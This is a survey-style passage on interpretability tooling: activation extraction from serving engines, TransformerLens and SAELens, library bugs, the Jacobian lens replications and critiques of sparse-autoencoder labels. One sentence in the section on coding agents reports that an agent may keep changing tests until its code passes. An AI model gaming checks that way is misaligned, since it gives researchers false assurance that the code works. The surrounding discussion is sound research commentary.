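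- **Continuous batching.** The engine joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list. Requests of 5, 40 and 900 tokens become 945 vectors in a row, and a hook can't tell from the array where one text ends and the next begins.
- **Chunked prefill.** It splits a long prompt into several runs, so the activations for one document arrive in pieces.
- **Tensor parallelism.** Each graphics card holds a slice of every layer. A hook on one card may see only a partial result, while a hook on all of them after they have exchanged results collects the same data several times.
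- **CUDA graphs.** The engine records a sequence of operations once and replays it without going back through the Python code, where a researcher's hook would normally run.

Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and needed activations for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken almost a year. The engineers modified SGLang to copy the residual stream at the end of a layer, where the eight GPUs have just combined their results. They did without CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up text generation, because they were processing existing text. Background processes moved the activations off the GPUs, sorted them by document and wrote them to disk, where they took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire reports that eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate,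 the whole set takes 60 hours on one eight-GPU machine or six hours on ten.

vLLM itself now has an option for extracting activations, but Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, written by the developers of a competing tool, notes that its documented version saves only the hidden states of the prompt. Someone studying how a model reasons also needs the activations from the text it writes.

vLLM-Lens, a plug-in published under the UK government's GitHub account, solves the batching problem by using vLLM's own records of where each request starts in the long list. It can therefore steer one user's tokens without changing the neighbouring ones. The paper *vLLM-Lens* reports a test that generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, and saved one layer's residual stream at every token. The plug-in was 8.1 times as fast as *transformers*, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's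 vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was only about 20% slower than vLLM without any extraction.

The developers ran this comparison on the cluster they had optimised their code for, and they found that a planned nnsight release was just as fast on one card. On 16 H100 cards, they ran three lie-detection probes (small classifiers that read activations) on 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes. However, the plug-in gives access only to the residual stream, so researchers must add a hook to switch off an attention head.

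### interp-engine

Many visitors use Neuronpedia's models at the same time, so the site needs speed as well as detailed access. Lin (2026) presented the site's own engine, interp-engine, in *Introducing* on 31 August 2026. It runs on vLLM by default and adds 34 standard hook points for reading and changing activations. The hook points have the same names from GPT-2 to Gemma 4 and also cover newer designs with several parallel residual streams. A companion tool suggests the smallest graphics card that can handle the model and hook points a user needs.

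Lin claims that interp-engine processes more than 40 times as much text per second as *transformers* when running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a second comparison, it returned a single result from Jacobian Lens, a relative of the logit lens, about seven times faster with the same output. Both figures come from the project itself and use a baseline that wasn't designed to serve many users, so much of the speedup probably comes from vLLM. The launch post doesn't compare interp-engine with plain vLLM on the same task, which would show how much the 34 hook points slow it down.

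Each optimisation above adds another way for a hook to record the wrong activations, such as those for a different token or only half of a vector. Lin reports checking more than 50 models against *transformers* and other interpretability engines, and finding errors in some of those engines. The validation scripts are public, so others can repeat the checks.

Serving engines are also poorly suited to research that needs gradients. Backpropagation needs the intermediate values of the whole run, but a serving engine discards them as soon as possible to make room for more requests. Attribution patching and trained interventions therefore still require the slower libraries. The launch post for interp-engine covers reading and steering but doesn't mention gradients.

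In the table, "own hardware" includes rented machines.

| Tool | Approach | Supported models | Largest practical size | Gradients | Who hosts the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HookedTransformer | rewrites the model | about two dozen families at version 2.0 | about 70 billion parameters, on several cards | yes | own hardware |
| TransformerBridge | wraps Hugging Face's code with adapters | 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at launch | whatever the cards hold; some models above 100 billion unverified | yes | own hardware |
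| nnsight | inserts deferred changes into the original | any PyTorch model | 405 billion, through NDIF | yes | own hardware or NDIF |
| nnterp | adds common names to nnsight | over 50 variants | whatever the cards hold | yes, through nnsight | own hardware |
| pyvene | applies configured interventions | PyTorch models | whatever the cards hold | yes | own hardware |
| vLLM-Lens | adds residual stream access to vLLM | models that vLLM can run | 1 trillion, on 16 cards | no | own hardware |
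| interp-engine | adds 34 hook points to vLLM | over 50 validated | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the launch benchmark | none announced | own hardware or Neuronpedia |

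## How much did shared tools lower the cost of entering the field?

To produce a first interpretability result, a newcomer has to learn the methods, write the code, find a computer that can run the model and often get a trained dictionary such as an SAE. Other people then need a way to inspect the result. Shared tools helped far more with some of these steps than with others, and free models and notebooks also made entry easier.

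### Learning the methods

Nanda's beginner's guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, treats learning TransformerLens as a core goal. It advises people new to machine learning code to work in an online notebook so that they don't lose time setting up a computer. For practice, it recommends Callum McDougall's tutorials, which include exercises, solutions and diagrams.

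McDougall also wrote the interpretability exercises for ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers that publishes its course material. In a comment on Manifund, he called TransformerLens "invaluable to the creation of ARENA" and to many people he knows. He was supporting a funding request for the library, so he wasn't neutral, but few people have seen more beginners use it.

TransformerLens makes the fourth week of the course easier to teach. Because it has named hook points, the teacher doesn't first have to explain how each model packs its queries, keys and values. According to *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial companion page, students learn how induction heads work and use the library to check each step inside a model. They start with attention patterns, which are only clues, then measure how much each head contributes to the output, and then look for the mechanism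 in the weights.

ARENA has students write some of the code that libraries would otherwise provide. *New ARENA material* announced eight sets of exercises in early 2026, including one on attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others on a single prompt. Students first build a graph from scratch by attaching the hooks, running the backward passes that give the gradient between each pair of nodes, and writing the code that prunes the graph. They then use circuit-tracer, a library that automates these steps and makes it easier to run experiments on the finished graph.

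Each exercise set takes one or two days, so all eight take 8 to 16 days, and the announcement recommends building a transformer from scratch first. Preparing the exercises is also a lot of work. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes how they grow out of replications of research papers and the diagrams the replicator drew or had in mind while working. No library replaces that work, so beginners who say that TransformerLens got them started may owe as much to the course as to the software.

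Universities now teach with similar tools. In Carcassi's *Mechanistic interpretability for uncovering world models*, a master's course in Amsterdam, students attend lectures and present papers in the first week, then start group projects with existing libraries in the second. The course is worth 6 credits, or 168 hours of study at the usual Dutch rate.

### Writing the code

Early researchers worked with handwritten PyTorch hooks, as Dumas notes in his account of the field's software. This code uses one to switch off head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the same experiment as in the first TransformerLens example:

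```python
def switch_off(module, args):
    heads = args[0].clone()
    heads[:, :, 576:640] = 0
    return (heads,)

layer = hf_model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj
handle = layer.register_forward_pre_hook(switch_off)
new_logits = hf_model(**inputs).logits
handle.remove()
```

The version written without a library is hardly longer than the TransformerLens version. The difficulty is knowing that `c_proj` receives the outputs of all twelve heads side by side, 64 numbers each, so that head 9 has entries 576 to 639. In Llama 3.1 8B the corresponding module is `o_proj`, and each head has 128 numbers. Someone who knows all this saves little work by installing a library for one experiment on one model. A library saves more work for newcomers, for anyone who compares several models, and in experiments that need many activations at once.

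### Computing power and trained dictionaries

Any savings in computing power come from hosted services such as NDIF and Neuronpedia, or from reusing what others have already computed, because a library doesn't make the model smaller.

Training Bloom's twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small took about 36 hours, not counting earlier attempts, but a newcomer can download one, about 151 megabytes, with a single function call. Not having to train SAEs is probably the largest saving for people who want to study features rather than training methods, and the saving grows with the size of the model.

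### Showing the result

Neuronpedia's feature pages save researchers from generating and hosting their own dashboards, and the site has since done something similar for attention heads. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes an update to the site's HeadVis tool that lets visitors test a head on their own text and share the result as a link. Lin and Chanin's example checks whether a head is an induction head, which the TransformerLens demo notebook does with a handwritten hook.

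### How many people use the tools?

Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote on Manifund in 2025 that over 500 public GitHub repositories rely on TransformerLens, including some owned by Meta, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which evaluates AI models. The count is best treated as a rough claim, because he was urging readers to donate to the library and didn't say how he counted them.

Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. GitHub finds dependencies in the files where a project lists the packages it needs, so a homework exercise counts as much as a long research project, while a notebook that installs TransformerLens in its first line may not count at all. The count can also miss copied code. *saev*, a package for training SAEs on image models, began as a copy of a copy of Bloom's code and doesn't have to list SAELens as a dependency.

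Other figures come from services that track software packages. The TransformerLens figures come from Ecosyste.ms' *neelnanda-io/transformerlens* and DepScope's *transformer-lens* (2026). The SAELens figures come from Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*, an earlier Ecosyste.ms page, and DepScope.

| | TransformerLens | SAELens |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 954 in May 2024 | 53 in June 2024, 313 in April 2025 |
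| Downloads | 19,350 a week in April 2026 | 2,577 a month in June 2024; 16,800 a month in April 2025; 18,241 a week around May 2026 |
| Packages that depend on it | no figure | 2 in June 2024, 2 in April 2025 |

The last row shows that the number of dependent packages is a poor measure of how widely a research tool is used. SAELens' monthly downloads grew 6.5-fold in ten months, but the number of packages built on it stayed at two. Most researchers use the library in scripts and notebooks that they never publish as packages.

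Download counts don't measure the number of users either, because automated tests and mirror sites fetch packages repeatedly, while a stored copy on one computer can serve many installations. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide to Python's package index, also says that a project with many downloads isn't necessarily good. The two libraries' 2026 figures overlap, since SAELens needs TransformerLens and normally installs it. If every SAELens download had fetched a new copy of TransformerLens, only about 1,100 of TransformerLens's 19,350 weekly downloads would have had another source. The real overlap must be smaller, because many computers already have a copy of TransformerLens when SAELens is updated.

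Citation counts would also be an unreliable measure of use, because researchers can use a library without citing it or cite one they haven't used. Dumas, for example, cites TransformerLens as an alternative to his own library, which is built on nnsight. TransformerLens's gallery lists eight pieces of research done with the library, mostly from 2023. These are examples of use, but the gallery can't measure how common that use is, because the project maintains the list itself and rarely updates it.

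No survey seems to count the tools used across interpretability papers. Nakauchi (2026), in *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models*, calls TransformerLens and nnsight the standard libraries for reading and changing activations. He also writes that such work used to require advanced expertise and that maturing tools have gradually lowered the barrier. The tools' developers believe this too, but he offers it as background, without measurements. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the literature, also names TransformerLens as a key practical tool. The review recorded whether an open implementation was available, which doesn't show which library each study used.

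### The Jacobian lens as a test

In July 2026 Anthropic published a new method, the Jacobian lens, with code. Outsiders began using it within weeks, and their projects show fairly clearly what people reuse and what they prefer to write themselves.

The logit lens, described earlier, reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. That fails if the model stores information differently along the way. Suppose a middle layer represents "Paris" by its first number, but the unembedding looks for it in the second. The Jacobian lens corrects for this by first multiplying the stream vector h by a matrix J:

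lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jh)).

J is the average, over many texts, of the derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at the chosen layer. In the example, it would have a large entry that carries the first number into the second. If J is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the result is the ordinary logit lens.

Computing J, called fitting the lens, is slow because each row needs its own backward pass. According to *jspace-lenses*, one outsider fitted a lens for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model overnight on an Apple laptop. The model's stream has 2,048 numbers, and the code handled 16 rows at a time, so each text took 128 backward passes, or about nine minutes. Forty texts took about six hours. At that speed, 1,000 texts, the number Anthropic used, would have taken more than six days.

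People can skip fitting a lens if somebody has already published one for their model. Neuronpedia launched its Jacobian lens pages on a Monday with two models and had twelve by Friday, when Lin and Chanin also announced ready-fitted lenses for 36 models, up to Llama 70B. The download page, *Jacobian Lens*, credits Anthropic's library for the fitting. A reply to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* pointed out that Neuronpedia had already trained the set of lenses that the reviewer planned to train for his team.

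The most independent project was *JLence*, whose author reimplemented the method on a Mac for four Qwen and Gemma models in a few hundred lines of code. According to the README, the blog post it worked from had no public code. The project uses PyTorch and Hugging Face's *transformers* but neither TransformerLens nor nnsight. The author therefore had to solve problems that interpretability libraries are meant to handle, writing a loader for the different model families and a set of hooks, including a fix for the changed return values in newer versions of *transformers*.

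The replication was still thorough. Its check of multiplication by J against small real changes to the stream found differences of 0.5 to 2.1%. Five of six main findings held up. For instance, when Gemma 2 9B had to complete a sentence about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did. The sixth finding, that removing the directions found by the lens harms reasoning in particular, did not hold up. In the same model, removing them lowered multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%, which is too close to count as a selective effect.

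Several other projects relied much more on shared code:

| Project | What it reused | What its author added |
|---|---|---|
| *JLence* | general packages and open models | loader, hooks, lens, tests and experiments |
| *jspace-lenses* (DeepSeek) | Anthropic's estimator and file format | a fitted lens |
| *jspace lenses* (five models) | Anthropic's implementation | fitted lenses and evaluation data |
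| *jspace-lenses* (Llama and Qwen) | the published method | a different estimator and lenses fitted on 1,000 prompts |
| *Jacobian Lens Playground* | Anthropic's code and Neuronpedia's lenses | a web app and a script for fitting and uploading new lenses |

The common file format lets the DeepSeek lens work with both its author's software and Anthropic's, and lets the playground add compatible lenses from any Hugging Face repository to its menu. *Jacobian Lens*, another collection of fitted lenses, prints its script, which loads a model and 100 texts and passes them to Anthropic's `fit` function, so its author didn't have to write the hard part.

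A self-described beginner with an old Intel Mac ported the method to run without a graphics card and compared its lens with the logit lens on 60 prompts. The logit lens predicted the model's next token better in all 11 layers tested of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. The beginner first fitted the ported lens on only 30 texts, but refitting it on 150 made little difference.

This result is more consistent with *JLence* than it seems. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and in *JLence* it also did about as well as the Jacobian lens in the middle layers of the smallest Qwen model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens's top token matched the model's final choice 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. Another engineer found that adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J was enough to beat the logit lens at a middle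 layer of GPT-2 medium. The negative result is therefore a good reason not to replace the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on small models, but it is little evidence about Anthropic's much larger ones.

### Was it the tools?

The outsiders succeeded in large part because companies had published the parameters of their models. Every project in the table depended on such an open-weight model, and no library could have replaced it. Free notebooks gave beginners access to graphics cards. Fellowships paid for people's time and put them in touch with experienced researchers; Bloom trained his first public SAEs in such a programme.

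Rising interest could also explain the download figures, even if the libraries saved nobody any time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published large sets of SAEs in 2024, while SAELens' downloads were growing so quickly. More people wanted to try the method, and they would have downloaded whatever software was available.

Nobody appears to have run a direct test, which would give similar beginners the same model, notebook and task, let half of them use a library, and compare how long they took. The nearest substitute is work on the Jacobian lens, where everyone had access to the same models, notebooks and paper. But the comparison isn't fair because people chose their own approach, and confident programmers may be more likely to start from scratch.

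It suggests that libraries save a capable programmer days of work on a project like this one, but that the programmer could finish it without them. Published lenses matter more for large models, where an outsider without a budget depends on someone else's work. Llama 70B has about 54 times as many parameters as the DeepSeek model, and its residual stream is four times as wide, so fitting a lens takes roughly 215 times as much computation per text. At the laptop's speed, 40 texts would take almost eight weeks, and the model wouldn't fit in the laptop's memory.

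### Do coding agents make libraries unnecessary?

The beginner who tested GPT-2 had an AI write all the code. A few years earlier, someone who was neither a researcher nor a developer could hardly have ported a new method to an unsupported computer. If an agent can write the hooks for any model on request, one of the original reasons for TransformerLens weakens.

ARENA used to recommend doing its exercises without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, because students should understand details such as the matrix multiplications in attention. *New ARENA material* now leans towards letting more people use language models to get through the material faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile. It still argues that ARENA's material has advantages over giving Claude Code a paper. The notebooks have been tested, so students don't waste time on outdated library versions, and the explanations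 connect each topic to the rest of the field. Some exercises also teach scepticism, including one that asks students to find out why a steering experiment failed. *New ARENA material* argues that an agent is good at a first draft, but that after further rounds it may change the tests until its code passes.

Agents can also increase the use of libraries, because third-party developers write instructions telling agents which ones to use. Orchestra Research has packaged such instructions for Bloom and Chanin's SAELens, and users of the Hermes agent can install them with one command. The package contains code for loading, training and steering with SAEs, explains what changed in version 6, and lists bad settings alongside better ones. For example, it recommends increasing the sparsity penalty over the first 1,000 steps, because applying the full penalty at once can leave many features dead. For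 tasks that don't need an SAE, it recommends TransformerLens or pyvene.

An agent with these instructions will probably use SAELens instead of writing its own training loop, and avoid options that no longer exist. But it will also repeat the instructions' mistakes. The recommended L1 penalty is λ = 0.00008. Under the loss function given earlier, this shrinks an active feature by λ/2, or 0.00004, while the same settings rescale the activations to an average length of about 28, so the penalty would barely keep the features sparse. The value looks like it was left over from an older version that used a different scale. The instructions include a check that 50 to 200 features are active per token, so a careful agent should notice the problem.

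Some developers build tools mainly for agents. *NeuronScope MCP Server* lets an agent call a command to trace the effect of a model's components on one prompt. The server uses TransformerLens, with support for 249 models and aliases, so the agent doesn't have to write any TransformerLens code.

People are still involved. In July 2026 Lin and Chanin reported a surge of community contributions to SAELens, though they didn't say how much of the code came from agents. Most likely, agents will take over much of the routine programming, while both people and agents keep using shared libraries for tested code, common file formats and trained weights, which are hard to recreate. Download counts will then become even harder to interpret, because an agent that sets up a new environment for every task may download the same library dozens of times for one researcher.

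## How can shared tools mislead researchers?

A mistake in a shared library affects everyone who uses it to load the same model, while a mistake in a private script affects only one project. It also undermines replication, because two teams that use the same library can get the same wrong result. Researchers also use each other's feature labels, and they tend to study models for which somebody has already trained a dictionary.

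### Errors in the code

HookedTransformer's version of Llama 2 once produced logits that differed from the original model's by up to about 1. Two contributors, obalcells and andyrdt, reduced the error to about 0.0001, according to the release notes for TransformerLens 1.11. A logit that is 1 too high multiplies that token's odds against any other by e ≈ 2.7. If the logit for "Mary" is 1 too high and the logit for "John" is 1 too low, the logit difference is off by 2, half the clean value of 4 in the earlier patching example. The model can still write fluent text with errors of this size, so a user has little reason to suspect them.

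Version 2.2 corrected a simpler mistake. An attention layer multiplies its heads' results by an output matrix and then adds a learned constant, the output bias. For models loaded at 4 bits per parameter, the code left out this bias, so all later layers read a residual stream that lacked it. This affected only people who had compressed a model with output biases, usually because the model was too big for their graphics card. The release notes "highly recommended" that everyone update immediately, because the release improved accuracy across the board. Contributors also wrote a notebook that compares the library with Hugging Face's code. The library's GPT-2, its most heavily used model, had differed slightly from Hugging Face's, and they changed it to match exactly.

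Llama 3.1 had a problem with the rotation of queries and keys that encodes token positions. In a head with 128 numbers, pair j of these numbers turns by

base^(−2j/128) radians per token, with j running from 0 to 63.

Llama 3.1 uses a base of 500,000 for its rotary position embeddings, while many older models use 10,000. For two tokens 100 positions apart, dimension pair 32 should turn by 100/√500,000 = 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees. With the older base, it would turn by 1 radian, or 57 degrees. A wrong base distorts the attention patterns, which are often the first thing a researcher looks at. The changes listed for TransformerLens 2.8.1 include the correct base for Llama 3.1 and a notebook for comparing logits between models.

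Other faults are easier to notice. Models in the Bloom family (unrelated to Joseph Bloom) produced "weird outputs" when they reused stored keys and values while generating text, until TransformerLens fixed this in version 2.9.

Users can also find inconsistencies without a reference model. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, the GitHub user louislichen got different results from circuit-tracer when running the same prompts one at a time and as a batch. When the texts in a batch have different lengths, software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If attention doesn't ignore these tokens, or if they shift the position count, the result for one text depends on the lengths of the others. A proposed change to TransformerLens fixed the problem for the plain model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the problem came back in circuit-tracer's own model class. Sentences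 with equal numbers of tokens, such as the John and Mary pair, need no padding and should be unaffected.

Automatic tests catch only some of these errors. In *Contributing*, TransformerLens' maintainers ask contributors to test new features on GPT-2 small or even smaller models, because the project's GitHub test machines have no graphics cards. GPT-2 doesn't rotate its queries and keys, so no test on it can reveal a wrong rotation base.

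Some differences between a library's version of a model and the original are hard to avoid. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to the few experts with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.3001 and 0.3000, a rounding error can reverse their order and send the token through different parameters. For Mixtral, one such model, TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the absolute logit error at half precision. The maintainers recommend loading such models without changing the weights.

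The validation of interp-engine on more than 50 models seems to be the broadest comparison so far. Lin writes that it exposed "multiple incorrect outputs in other engines", which his project helped to correct. In the announcement, he doesn't name the engines or describe the faults, so researchers can't use it to decide whether an earlier result needs rerunning.

It is safer to compare the model under study with Hugging Face's version before starting, which takes only a few lines:

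```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

name = "gpt2"   # replace with the model under study
ours = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained(name, device="cpu")
reference = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)
tokens = ours.to_tokens("When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave")

with torch.no_grad():
    a = ours(tokens).log_softmax(-1)
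    b = reference(tokens).logits.log_softmax(-1)
print((a - b).abs().max())
```

The code compares log probabilities because HookedTransformer shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which would look like an error if the code compared raw logits. A result near 0.0001 is fine, but one near 1 means the outputs don't match. The check needs a long text as well as a short one because a wrong rotation base causes larger errors between tokens that are far apart. The check covers only the output, so a hook can still return a different activation from the one its name suggests even when the output is correct.

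### How far can readers trust a label?

Researchers can check a library's output against the original model's, but they have no correct description of a feature to check its label against. Instead, they usually score how well the label predicts the feature's activations.

The first large set of automated labels scored badly even on this measure. OpenAI's 2023 study had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Jing Huang and colleagues then tested explanations from this set more strictly, including by checking whether changing a neuron had the effect its explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and changing their neurons had little or none of the implied effect.

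Sparse autoencoder features generally get better scores than neurons, but the way researchers choose test texts can inflate those scores. Feature 1,430, labelled as responding to web addresses, is active on one token in 20,000. Suppose a broad label for such a feature covers every token where it is active and also, wrongly, one in every thousand other tokens. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, more than 99% of the label's predictions are right. In 20,000 tokens of ordinary text, the label correctly predicts activity on one token and wrongly predicts it on about 20, so its precision is below 5%. A reader who finds the label in a search and assumes that the feature responds to everything the label describes will usually be wrong.

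A good auto-interpretability score doesn't show that the language model has learned anything. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got scores similar to those for trained models, as McCann (2026) summarises in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. A random transformer's activations still depend on which token it received, so a feature can respond to "cat" and earn an accurate label although the model has learned nothing about cats.

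McCann himself objects that an accurate label may fit many features. He analysed labels that experts had written for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a small research model. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features in 18 layers. The experts' notes show that these features differ. For instance, some respond mainly in algebra or scientific texts, and others predict words such as "are".

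He also expresses the loss in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, and the label provides 6.65 of them on average. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among 2^2.85 ≈ 7.2 equally likely features. A claim that a model "uses the plural noun feature" is therefore much less specific than it sounds, unless it includes the feature's layer and number.

The 82.1% is probably not a good estimate for Neuronpedia. The labels come from a project on circuits, and nearly all of the most common ones concern singular and plural, so labels for a random sample of features would overlap less. McCann expects automated labels to be at least as repetitive as human ones, but he didn't test any. He also counts only identical wordings. Language models tend to write labels longer than the three words typical here, so two of their labels could describe the same thing in different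 words. His easier remedy, dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it, has the same weakness because labels that use synonyms avoid the penalty.

His other proposal is more convincing. It takes a feature and a similar one, finds texts that activate only the first and texts that activate only the second, and asks a language model to use the first feature's label to tell which texts are which. If both features respond to plural nouns, the label "plural nouns" would not help the model do better than chance. With the suggested eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, the test needs 64 judgements per feature, or nearly 17 million for one SAE with 262,000 features.

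A better label can't always solve the problem. *DECODE* (2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which an SAE arbitrarily divides one concept between two features. For example, one feature might respond to a random half of mathematical terms and the other to the rest. Both look clean on their dashboards, and both can score well because the usual tests examine one feature at a time. The fault is in the dictionary, and a user can find it only by comparing the two features.

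### The case against sparse autoencoders

Critics also worry that convenient tools influence which questions researchers ask. A beginner can learn TransformerLens on GPT-2 small, download Bloom's SAEs for the same model and find the dashboards ready on Neuronpedia. Using a different model or method takes more work and leaves fewer earlier results to compare with. In the survey behind nnsight, most of the recent papers studied models far weaker than the best open ones, which fits this account. Relying on one small model could mislead researchers. For example, testing the Jacobian lens only on GPT-2 small would have suggested that the older logit lens is better.

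The concern with SAEs is that developers kept improving them without checking whether they were useful. Developers had mostly compared SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction error, which SAELens can plot during training. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether better scores on those two measures make SAEs more useful. They trained more than 200 SAEs and evaluated them on eight measures, including how well they separate concepts and whether a user can remove knowledge from the model. Gains in sparsity and reconstruction didn't reliably lead to gains elsewhere. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction, so someone choosing by the usual training plots would have rejected them, but they were clearly better at separating concepts, and this advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

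SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another. AxBench, the Stanford steering benchmark from 2025, compares them with other methods. A steered Gemma 2 model has to carry out an instruction such as "write a poem" while working in a concept such as baseball. Another language model gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall rating is the harmonic mean of the three,

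rating = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept),

and it is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent poem without baseball gets nothing, and neither does a page that repeats "baseball" a hundred times. A perfect poem that mentions baseball awkwardly gets 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

AxBench also tests detection, meaning how well a method recognises texts that contain the concept. There, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages over two model sizes and two layers each were:

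| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask the model for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA: train a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus average without | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

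The last two rows show that poor labels explain most of the SAEs' failure at detection, because a feature chosen with examples does almost as well as the other methods. Choosing the feature that best detects a concept didn't improve steering at all, so a feature that detects baseball, for example, may not make the model write about it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put more into SAEs than almost anyone, and in March 2025 it published negative results. The team tested how well classifiers recognised harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training examples. A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect even on the new kinds. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on new kinds of request. Using SAEs trained on chat data closed about half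 of that gap. The team then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Nanda and McDougall, who had done much to make these methods accessible to outsiders, both co-wrote the report on these results.

### The replies

Dana Arad and colleagues answered later in 2025 that people had been steering models with the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to the input, while others mainly affect the output. Dropping features with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as effective.

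Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, built on this and also replaced the automated labels. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature predicts a tag for a post if it is active on more than a set share of the post's tokens. For each feature and tag, they chose the share that gave the best F1 score and adjusted the score for how common the tag is. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with almost no effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They tuned the procedure on seven of the forums and one layer of Gemma 2 9B, leaving four forums and a second layer for testing.

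For each pair, they tried 20 steering strengths on 20 instructions, and used cross-validation so that they never chose a strength using the answers they scored. The features came close to LoRA's published performance on AxBench but scored below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, since the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. They are right, but the unfairness won't matter to someone who only wants text about a topic such as baseball.

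The result shows that some SAE features steer well. It doesn't show that a user can pick any concept and find a feature for it, because the procedure keeps only the best matches among thousands of combinations. The procedure also needs labelled data, and the main attraction of SAEs is that they find concepts without it. Anyone who has thousands of tagged posts could train a probe or LoRA on them directly. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that SAE features don't control anything, but leaves the practical case against SAEs mostly intact.

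Jørgensen and Hansen also show how a shared tool affected the original verdict. They note that AxBench used SAEs with many active features per token because Neuronpedia had already annotated them. Earlier work had suggested that sparser SAEs steer better, so this choice could have hurt the method's results. But in their own tests, both kinds could steer. The labels and the choice of features more likely hurt the results.

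In another reply, from 2025, Kenny Peng and colleagues accepted the negative results but argued that SAEs are good for discovering concepts nobody had thought of, even if they are poor for acting on known ones. AxBench and DeepMind's probing test both start from a known concept, so neither measures discovery. This seems to be the best remaining argument for SAEs. It also makes the quality of labels more important, because researchers looking for unknown concepts have little else to go by.

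### Are neurons good enough?

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata questions the reason for building SAEs, which is that single neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative directions in which it can respond. In extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses on his Substack, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

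One of his examples is a famous neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. He had seen its grid of example images hundreds of times before he asked what the images had in common and decided that the neuron detects a V shape. The same could happen with any popular dashboard. If everyone looks at the same examples with the same explanation in mind, they can go years without seriously testing it.

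If Cammarata is right, a research group can save a lot of money by using a model's own neurons instead of training an SAE, which takes terabytes of stored activations for a model as large as Kimi K2. This would reduce the usefulness of SAELens the most, since TransformerLens already gives access to neurons and Neuronpedia has added millions of them.

It is too early to stop funding SAE tools on this basis. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary, and Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. Nanda's objection about partial explanations is also hard to dismiss, given the history of automated labels. Having "one main job" doesn't rule out side jobs, and a rare side job may be the one that matters for safety. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even the unexplained 2 to 4% would be between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. The same objection applies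 to SAEs, whose labels are also incomplete and whose error term contains whatever the dictionary missed. A fair test would give both methods the same task and budget, with SAE training counted in the budget.

### Did the tools cause the concentration?

The dates mostly suggest that shared libraries did not cause researchers' interest in GPT-2 small or SAEs. GPT-2 small had been available for three years when Nanda wrote his library, which he deliberately designed for small models. Anthropic published its influential SAE results in October 2023, four months before Bloom released his set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and six months before SAELens became a package. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then trained much larger SAEs. None of these companies needed an outsider's library to become interested in the method, and DeepMind's team later lost much of its interest for reasons unrelated to software.

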